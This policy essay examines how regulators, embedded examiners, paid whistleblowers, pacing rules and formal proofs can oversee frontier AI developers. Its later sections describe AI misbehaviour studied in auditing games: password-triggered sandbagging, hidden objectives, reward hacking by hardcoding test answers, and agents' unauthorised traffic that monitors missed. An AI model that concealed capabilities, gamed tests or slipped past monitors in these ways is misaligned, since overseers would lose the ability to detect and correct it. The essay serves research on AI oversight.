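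A very detailed standard would also become a technology-based rule, which works poorly in a fast-changing industry. The specialists could instead say what every developer's plan must cover. A developer might have to list the points at which it could lose control of a model, set a limit for each, and name the person who must act when the model crosses that limit. Specialists would still need to judge whether the plans were adequate, but with only about five frontier developers, a small team could read every plan closely. The other examiners could then check thousands of training tasks, tests and agent sessions against those plans. Comparing the plans would also reveal a developer that had promised too little, though this would not work if every developer had done so.

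This arrangement would use scarce expertise sensibly, but it assumes that good plans lead to safer systems and that nobody has falsified the records. Cryptographic evidence might one day help show that the records are genuine. The arrangement also requires the government to find its few specialists soon. OpenAI is already working on a framework that codifies its own practices, and if no public body can write a better one, examiners may end up checking developers against the developers' own standards.

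## The case for paying insiders to report

A developer can falsify its records, or keep good records of the wrong things, and an examiner may never find out. But some of the developer's employees will probably know. The engineer who set up the monitoring knows which agents it misses, and the safety team knows which of its objections management overruled. A supervisor that hears from these people only has to confirm the problem, which usually takes less skill than finding it. Any employee who already knew about the software setting that undermined Anthropic's monitors could have explained it in an email, whereas METR's visitor needed three weeks at the company to discover it.

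AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, argues in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that employees are much better placed than a regulator to notice a risk, because few outsiders understand the technology or the culture of the companies. According to the guide, whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits expose only 16.5%. These figures may overstate how well whistleblowing would work in AI, because two researchers at the same developer may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas accountants mostly agree on what fraud is.

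Insiders can also report only what someone has noticed. As agents take over more of the work inside AI companies, fewer employees will be close enough to see what goes wrong.

People who do see something have good reasons to keep quiet, and a reward is meant to offset the risk of reporting. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, at least 90% of whom were insiders. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67% of the 30, and reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57%. The ranges reflect cases where the facts are unclear. Retaliation and career harm are probably worse in famous cases than on average, but those are the cases a potential informant will have heard of.

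### How the SEC programme works

The usual model is the programme Congress created in 2010 for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Its rules are in § 78u–6 of the U.S. Code.

The SEC's whistleblower process starts with a tip about a possible violation of securities law. The informant can stay anonymous by using a lawyer, though the SEC must learn their name before it pays them. The tip has to contain "original information", which means it comes from the informant's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC doesn't already have it from somebody else. Informants also have to volunteer it, so an employee who waits until investigators ask about the subject generally gets nothing.

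The SEC then investigates. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency posts a notice, and anyone who thinks their tip led to the result has 90 days to claim an award. The award must be between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects.

Suppose an accountant reports that their employer has inflated its revenue, and the SEC collects a $10 million penalty. The accountant's award will be between $1 million and $3 million. The SEC presumes the maximum award when that is $5 million or less, so the accountant would normally receive the full $3 million. The exceptions are for informants who gave little help, took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. When the maximum is above $5 million, the agency weighs how important the information was and how much the informant helped. If the company has no money to pay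 the penalty, the accountant gets nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who saved its staff a great deal of time but was paid nothing because the agency had collected nothing.

SEC staff may not reveal information that could identify an informant, except in court proceedings or when sharing it with other authorities. An employer that fires or demotes an informant for reporting can be made to reinstate them, pay them double their lost wages with interest, and cover their legal costs. The National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post-Digital Realty* explains that the Supreme Court held in 2018 that this protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, which excludes those who have reported only inside their company. Yet three-quarters of award recipients first tried to raise their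 concerns internally, according to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies.

The SEC can also punish a company just for making employees sign an agreement that would stop them from contacting the agency. This helps because many employees don't know when such an agreement is unenforceable, so they obey it. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* mentions one case that ended in an $18 million penalty.

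*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in total in the year to September 2026. The year before, it made 48 awards worth $60 million. The largest award the agency has listed was $279 million, in 2023.

The False Claims Act, an older law, instead lets a person who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government sue on the government's behalf. The Justice Department may take over the case, but if it declines, the person can usually continue without it. Beri and Baker put the informant's share at 15 to 25% of what the government recovers. An SEC informant can't do much if the agency ignores the tip, whereas a private suit can go ahead even when officials are slow, timid or under political pressure. But a court then has to interpret the evidence without an expert agency having reviewed it first,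 and the Act only covers fraud on the government. A developer could be sued under it for lying about its safeguards to win a federal contract, but not for endangering the public when no government money was involved.

### What the law offers AI employees in December 2026

California's *SB 53* is the main American law on the subject. Under it, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a later punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed it anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send informants monthly updates and usually tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

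However, the AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a hidden training run while fixing something else probably doesn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer, but only for reporting a breach of the law, not a danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the protection. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The AI law offers no reward for reporting.

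The EU also protects whistleblowers without paying them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act builds on its general Whistleblower Directive. In November 2025, the EU AI Office opened an online channel for reporting breaches. The office can receive anonymous reports, but it doesn't give informants a share of any fine.

In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend federal protection, but no reward, to current and former employees and independent contractors across the industry. It was still pending in August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the bill would require companies only to refrain from retaliating. Even so, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and dozens of others wrote to Senate leaders in September about the minimum they wanted from a federal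 AI law, they left whistleblower protections out of that minimum and listed them among other measures that deserved attention (ARI, 2026).

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed in 2025, would pay people who report the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China and other restricted destinations. It would create a programme like the SEC's at the Commerce Department, with informants receiving a share of the fines. Beri and Baker also see chip smuggling as a good use for rewards, and suggest special visas for informants abroad. But the bill concerns where chips go, so it would not help an employee who is worried about a model. Both bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by early January 2027.

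The SEC's whistleblower programme already offers employees of AI developers one route to a reward. If a developer told investors that it monitored all its agents, and its managers knew that it didn't, an employee could report the false statement. But the SEC would be paying for information about a lie to investors, so it might have no case if the developer had admitted the problem in its filings.

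### What a reward would be worth

Suppose California and New York copied the SEC and paid informants 10 to 30% of each penalty. The table shows what an employee could receive, and includes a much larger penalty for comparison.

| Penalty collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum for each violation) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $3 million (New York's maximum for a repeat violation) | $300,000 | $900,000 |
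| $100 million (1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion) | $10 million | $30 million |

An informant in California might not even get the $100,000. The SEC pays informants only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and under the same rule an informant would receive nothing from a single maximum penalty there.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Some researchers have far more to lose. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. AI is a small field where people hear about each other, so rival companies may also be wary of hiring an informant.

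The comparison looks worse once it includes the odds. Reporting pays, in purely financial terms, if

*p × s × F > q × L*

where *p* is the chance that the tip leads to a penalty, *s* is the informant's share, *F* is the penalty, *q* is the chance of losing the job or equity, and *L* is what that loss would cost. Take an employee with $2 million at stake and a 50% chance of losing it, roughly the rate at which Beri and Baker's whistleblowers suffered in their careers. The expected loss is $1 million. If a good tip has a one in four chance of leading to a penalty, and the share is 30%, the penalty would have to exceed about $13 million for the employee to come out ahead. At a 10% share, it would have to exceed $40 million. California's maximum gives an expected reward of $75,000 at best.

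A one in four chance of an award may be too high an estimate. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 financial year and made 48 awards. Most of those tips were presumably poor, and two people sent about 12,000 of them, so a well-informed insider's chances are much better than 48 in 27,000, though the insider can't be sure of that in advance.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have a moral motive, and only one might have been motivated by money alone. A reward may therefore not need to cover everything a whistleblower loses by reporting, but only make the loss bearable for someone who already wants to speak, such as an employee with a mortgage and no savings. Rewards could also weaken the moral motive. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting, though they think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

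### Larger penalties, fixed awards and a fund

The simplest remedy is to raise the penalties. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would amend the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to fine companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation. These fines would apply to violations of the whistleblower law itself, such as retaliation, but a legislature could use the same scale for safety violations. As the table shows, an award from a fine of that size could make up for the loss of most careers.

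Beri and Baker would also give AI informants a larger percentage than the SEC does if penalties stay low. This can't help much in California, because even an entire $1 million penalty is less than some employees would lose by reporting. Paying out the whole penalty would also be unwise. If a reward were larger than the penalty, a company and an employee could arrange a violation together, report it and split the profit.

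Another option is a fixed award, for example $5 million for information that leads a developer to stop a dangerous training run. The employee would know roughly what to expect and would have no reason to wait for the violation, and therefore the fine, to grow. The SEC has to guard against such waiting, and cut eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay. A legislature could instead tie the award to the pay and equity the informant lost. That would be fairer to people who gave up a great deal, though it would pay senior employees more than junior ones for the same information.

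Fixed awards need a source of money other than the penalty in the case. The SEC has a dedicated fund, which it fills from penalties that it doesn't return to victims. The fund held about $319 million in September 2025. An AI supervisor that collected a few $1 million fines a year could never build a fund like that, but it could charge developers a levy. If five frontier developers each paid $10 million, the supervisor could make ten awards of $5 million.

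Paying insiders would attract bad tips as well as good ones, and an AI model can write a plausible false tip in seconds. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as they don't lead to fines. If they did, companies would expect to be fined regardless and have less reason to obey the law. But rejecting false tips takes competent staff, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI supervisor would need people who could tell a serious warning about a training run from a confused one, so paying for tips can't entirely replace expertise. But the supervisor would probably need fewer experts than if it had to find the problems itself.

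A reward programme would also need careful eligibility rules. The SEC doesn't pay staff of regulators or self-regulatory organisations, and it limits when auditors can receive awards, because reporting problems is already their job. An AI programme could reasonably treat embedded evaluators the same way. They would still need protection, and AIWI wants the federal bill to cover anyone who has access to a developer's systems under a written agreement, which would include them.

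### When nobody has broken a rule

Kokotajlo has said that the risks he worried about at OpenAI "weren't illegal yet". A company might run a powerful model internally with very little monitoring, or rush its safety tests to beat a competitor, without breaking any law. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations, so an employee who reported either practice could be fired and have no legal claim.

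Legislators can fix this for protection, and have partly done so. California's covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has complied with every rule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* objects that this definition leaves out most of the harm AI might do, such as bias in hiring. The federal bill would go further and protect people who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger.

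Rewards are harder to fix, because an informant paid a share of the penalty gets nothing if there is no penalty. California fines large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, which gives employees violations to report, but a company that promises very little in its framework is safer from both informants and examiners.

A general duty of care would narrow the gap, since seriously careless conduct would then be a violation even if no specific rule mentioned it. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a draft bill to include such a duty and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which could put California's protections at risk unless the federal law replaced them. A duty of care is also vague. An employee would have to guess whether a court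 would later call the company careless, and the company could argue that it did what its competitors were doing.

Alternatively, a supervisor could pay for useful warnings whether or not anyone had broken a rule. It might pay only if the information led it to demand a change, such as better monitoring or a delayed release. Officials would have wide discretion over who got paid, and an employee who had lost an ordinary argument about research might try to win it by reporting the company. The supervisor would also need the power to act on warnings about lawful conduct. If an engineer reports that a training run starting on Monday can't be safely contained, and no law forbids the run, a reward achieves little unless somebody can stop the run until the developer shows it is safe.

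## The case for holding back what cannot be examined

The other five proposals would help examiners keep up with developers, but this one would make developers wait. A developer would have to hold back a system, and perhaps put off training the next one, until somebody can tell whether the system is safe. Some supporters want the wait to end when a review does, others want a fixed number of days, and a few would stop development until researchers know how to make very capable AI safe.

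### Two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish two numbers for every new generation of models. The first is the time to build, from the start of training to readiness for release. The second is the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review it had defined in advance. The review should establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. The paper avoids the name "time to understand" because a review can be completed even if nobody ever fully understands the model.

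Suppose a developer builds a new generation every four months and each review takes six. A single review team would finish reviewing the first generation in month 10, when the developer had already built the second and was halfway through the third. The team would finish the second review eight months after the developer built that generation, and the third review after ten months. More teams could stop this delay from growing, but the developer would still start each generation before anyone had finished checking the last. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work "review debt".

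They don't think a check has to be faster than training, and they treat the difference in speed only as a warning. A rule published in advance would hold a developer back by stating what it must complete before the next step, such as certain tests or the investigation of certain incidents. If the developer in the example had to finish the whole review before starting its next training run, each generation would take ten months instead of four, which would give it a good reason to help make reviews faster.

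A developer could cheat by starting the clock on building late or by agreeing to a very narrow review, so the paper proposes that a supervisor time both the building and the review. Even accurate times wouldn't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how slow checking can be, even for a company with full access to its own records. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

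### Authority to stop

The paper first proposes only that developers publish the two numbers, which they could do without anyone's permission. The next step would be a contract giving an outside supervisor the authority to stop training runs above a stated amount of computing power, the release of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated test environment. The supervisor's team would work inside the developer, as embedded evaluators do, but would have the authority to stop these activities, whereas evaluators can only report what they find.

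All participating developers would pay into a fund that supports the team, and the person with the power to order a stop would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go first to a named senior employee, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. OpenAI says it can halt a research model within seconds. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who outside a company could give that order, and as far as they can see, no developer has named anyone.

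This power needs limits. The contract would state what evidence a stop requires and how long it can last, and would give the developer a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, because officials often have strong powers that they don't use. The Swiss regulator FINMA raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

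A contract binds only the companies that sign it. A developer told to stop years of work might withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, so the arrangement will eventually need a law, according to the paper. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, which gives them a stake in the idea.

### A wait before AI improves AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would instead fix the length of the wait in advance. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main passage. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later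 models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors, one after another, without any human intervening or understanding what is happening.

Suppose a developer finishes such a model on 1 March. The developer could still sell the model, if it passed any tests the law required, and could use it to look for security flaws. But the engineers working on the next model would have to use older AI until at least 30 April. Examiners would have two months to study the new model before it influenced its successor.

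A general pause would stop the training of new models. Amodei calls that "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing how fast AI develops, which can mean speeding up when institutions are coping well. Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve. The waiting period is at least specific enough to write into a law.

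It would also suit examiners with limited expertise. Checking which model wrote a change to the training code is process verification, and the company's logs should record this. Judging whether a new model is "significantly" more capable than the last is harder. A developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, or by arguing that its research is about safety, since a fix that makes training more reliable may improve both safety and capability.

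Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026) notes that safety and security work is exempt. The company has also delayed the main training of its next generation from November until at least January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused this delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.

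Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated how much these waits would slow AI development. If the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days because the company's research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that even a wait that sounds long can slow development only a little.

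In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. Häggström compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants it to stop rather than slow down.

### Who has to prove what

Any such plan has to settle what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the AI laws of California and New York, a developer can release a model without first persuading an official that it is safe. An official who wants to prevent the release needs legal authority and a reason. The opposite rule would hold the model back until the developer showed it was safe enough.

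When the evidence is good, the decision to release a model should be the same whether the supervisor must prove it unsafe or the developer must prove it safe. The two rules lead to different decisions when the evidence is inconclusive, which may be common with systems that exceed their examiners' expertise. An examiner may suspect that a model behaves well only during tests but be unable to prove it, and the developer may be equally unable to disprove it. The developer can then release the model if the burden of proof is on the supervisor, but must hold it back if the burden is on the developer.

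The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the records, runs the tests, and can do more research if the evidence is weak. It also earns the profit, while other people bear much of the risk. When the supervisor has to prove danger, a company gains by not looking for it, because a test it never ran can't count against it. If the company has to prove safety instead, it can't get permission without running the test. This would have helped at Silicon Valley Bank too, where examiners spent years collecting evidence of a weakness when the bank could have been required to show that it didn't exist.

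In the United States, for example, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective, mostly through trials that begin with a few people and gradually include more. The agency doesn't have to show that the drug is harmful. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that officials assume drug candidates often fail or have serious safety problems.

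AI developers could copy the gradual trials used for drugs, and OpenAI's separate reviews for staff use and public release already resemble them a little. But a drug trial measures what happens to patients, and nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model will try to escape its developer's control. Unlike a drug, a model might also notice that it is being tested. And a model can do harm before its release, which a drug sitting in the manufacturer's laboratory can't, so a supervisor would also need approval points before training and internal use.

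Amodei has moved in that direction. In the June essay, Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued that the government should be able to block a release that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. In November Amodei proposed extending this power to training and internal use. Someone would still have to find the risk unacceptable, though, so the burden is not fully on the developer. OpenAI's leaders have gone further in one respect by saying that companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

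### What waiting costs

Drug approval is also an example of how caution can do harm. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European approval, and he wants regulators to speed it up. New AI models arrive every few months, so a seven-year wait would amount to a ban. Even a much shorter wait would delay any benefits from the models, and some patients would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

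A long pause might also be hard to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment, which would dry up during a pause and be difficult to restart. It considers never developing superintelligence worse than running even a moderate risk of extinction. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) disagrees, arguing that people are unlikely to forget about such a useful technology and that regulating too much would do far less harm than regulating too little.

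If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and a review would prevent half of such disasters, the review is worth $500 million. A delay that costs less than that is worthwhile. But nobody can say whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million, and at one in a million the review is worth only $500,000. The case for waiting is stronger if the disaster could be permanent, and a wait of two months is easier to justify than one of ten years.

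Some critics also suspect that leading companies want rules because rules hurt their competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Oversight does have fixed costs, which large developers can bear most easily. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would not have to wait.

### Whether rivals would wait

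A company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would solve this within one country by making every developer wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that, without such a law, the supervisor's power to stop should take effect only once enough developers have signed. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company pause first, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if the others don't follow. Irving admits that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies usually dislike.

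Competition from China is a harder problem, since American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. By Lifland's figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two to five months of that lead, so the United States would probably stay ahead, though only narrowly if the lead is nearer six months. It would lose the lead if it waited the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small. Lifland would therefore pause at once and try to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume as slowly as possible if China refused.

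A delay might shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal the models or the methods behind them. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This helps only while Chinese developers are behind and depend on American work.

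### Deciding when a check is finished

If a model is held back until a review is complete, someone must be able to judge when the review is complete, and examiners who couldn't understand the model may not be able to. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that its model is safe, or stop until it can. Westover says that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgement while under great pressure to let the company continue. They might approve dangerous models, favour some companies over others, or hold a model back for too long.

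Westover prefers a rule that requires no such judgement, such as barring developers from using any model less than six months old for AI research. An examiner could enforce this with a calendar and the company's logs. The disadvantage is that the wait ends after six months regardless of what anyone has found, and a company could do no safety work in that time.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the review but define it before it begins, so that nobody can lower the standard when the result is disappointing. They accept that this only moves the judgement earlier, to when somebody decides what the review must include, and that a review can finish on time and still be wrong. Still, it helps that the experts would decide this before a company had billions of dollars depending on the answer.

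A law could combine the two kinds of wait by setting a minimum of 60 days for every significantly stronger model and letting the supervisor extend it if the review found a specific problem or the developer refused access. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, even though contested decisions seem unavoidable, because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh the risks of its own work.

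### Paying for the damage afterwards

A government could also let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks says it is up to developers to make sure their technology is safe, and describes the fears about AI as a panic. Liability would give developers a financial reason to take that responsibility seriously. It would not delay releases, and it would leave the decision to release with the company, which knows the most about the system. A court also has an easier job than an examiner in one way, because it looks at harm that has already happened and doesn't have to predict it.

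This works reasonably well for ordinary damage. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's network because of a careless setting, the hospital can sue, and the developer can pay for the repairs and will probably be more careful next time.

Liability works badly when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could earn $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the company shouldn't release the model. But it can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion and it expects to profit from the release. Money is also a poor remedy for irreversible harm. Courts can't compensate people who have died or recall a model that thieves have copied around the world, and they might not survive a large enough catastrophe.

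In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei calls for regulation in addition to liability. Developers would still have to pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with every rule. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

Compulsory insurance would fix part of the problem, since an insurer could pay claims that would bankrupt the developer. But insurers normally set prices from past claims and rely on customers not all suffering losses at once. There are no past claims for an AI catastrophe, and one might affect everyone together, so insurers would probably refuse to cover it or cap what they paid. An insurer that did offer cover would want to examine the model first, and would need the same scarce experts that the supervisor needs.

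## Can a less capable examiner check a more capable system?

Sometimes it doesn't matter how far behind the examiner is. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices involved. The problem is to decide whether some set of those choices can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. OpenAI's model found a method whose running time grows more slowly, and the company published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two days later, Fortnow and Gasarch's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the two complexity theorists' blog, called the hypothesis "toast", though its author had not verified the proof.

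### Why a machine-checked proof works

Somebody writes the claim as a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition. A small program called the kernel then goes through the proof and accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on understanding why it works. Because the kernel is short and every Lean proof relies on it, specialists can examine it thoroughly. Anyone who trusts the kernel only has to read the statement and its definitions.

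The length of a proof hardly matters when a computer checks it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. According to SiliconANGLE, the proof runs to 13 million lines, so nobody will read all of it. Anthropic reports that the only Lean code people wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem.

The statement is the weak point because Lean may verify a different theorem from the intended one, as Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. After OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked for this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement did express the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound on the running time. Szeider also calculated that the method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071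 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store. The hypothesis is false, but nobody can solve a practical problem faster as a result. An official who trusted the kernel and misread the statement might have panicked for no reason.

### Why "this model is safe" is different

An examiner can't ask for a Lean proof that a model is safe, because nobody knows how to write the statement to be proved. It would have to define harm exactly and cover everything users might ask, every tool the model might use and what people might do with its answers.

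Even uncontroversial claims can be hard to formalise. Fortnow and Gasarch's post *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step in a well-known proof that was so obvious an earlier write-up had left it out, but that was very complicated to express in Lean. AI may remove much of this difficulty, since OpenAI has now published a Lean proof of a result the post had used to illustrate the problem. But mathematicians already agreed on what the obvious step meant, and there is no such agreement on what counts as a safe model.

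Safety claims have no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof. One transcript can prove that a model will help an amateur break into a hospital's network, but a million harmless transcripts can't prove that it never will, because that claim covers every possible conversation. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases because mathematicians know the rules that govern all of them. Nobody has rules like that for predicting what a large model will do. A weaker examiner can therefore often confirm a danger that somebody else has found, but has much more trouble confirming that no danger exists.

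Some narrower claims do suit formal checking. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested this on records of deceptive AI agents. A language model picked out simple facts from the record, and conventional software then checked whether those facts broke a rule. The experiment paired judges of four sizes with agents of four sizes, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. When language models judged the records without the software, their accuracy fell as the agents got stronger. With the software, even the smallest judge did well against the largest agents, and much better than the best unaided judge. The method only works for deception that breaks a rule somebody has thought of and leaves evidence in the record.

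### Searching for what somebody has hidden

Researchers use auditing games to study how reassuring it is when competent people search a model and find nothing. In these games, one team trains a model to misbehave, and another tries to find out how it misbehaves without being told. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams with different levels of access searched a model for a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

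The UK AI Security Institute had a worse result with sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but could have harmless quirks that might look suspicious, such as switching languages. A blue team of about the same size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity.

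The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question brought out its full ability. But the same training improved some of the honest models, so the blue team still got only two of the five right.

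The paper recommends that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. A supervisor could require this training before accepting a test score. The supervisor would need permission to train the model and at least one correct answer to train it on. A correct answer is easy to get for an exam question, but may not be available for a task that no person or trusted model can do.

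Ten models (including five from an easier practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate how often such audits fail. The red team had also trained the models directly to underperform, so there was no written reasoning that might have revealed a plan to do so. On the other hand, real sandbaggers might resist the training that worked against these models. Supervisors should worry more that specialists couldn't pick out the sandbaggers, even though both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model far behind the frontier even then.

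People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each examination it could name ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right.

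With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Success also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour and how they had learned to hide it. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22% with the hardest, and nobody knows which group future frontier models will resemble.

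The investigator often had the right evidence but didn't see what it meant. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into their code. A tool for reading the models' internal activity picked up signs of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a suspicion is easy, while coming up with the right one is hard.

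*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors. They averaged 61% accuracy on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. More capable models didn't do noticeably better, though with only nine models the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. The models got almost everything right once the researchers told them what to compare. This is fairly good news for an examiner who is less capable than the system but has a good list of suspicions, perhaps from insiders, past incidents or problems at other developers.

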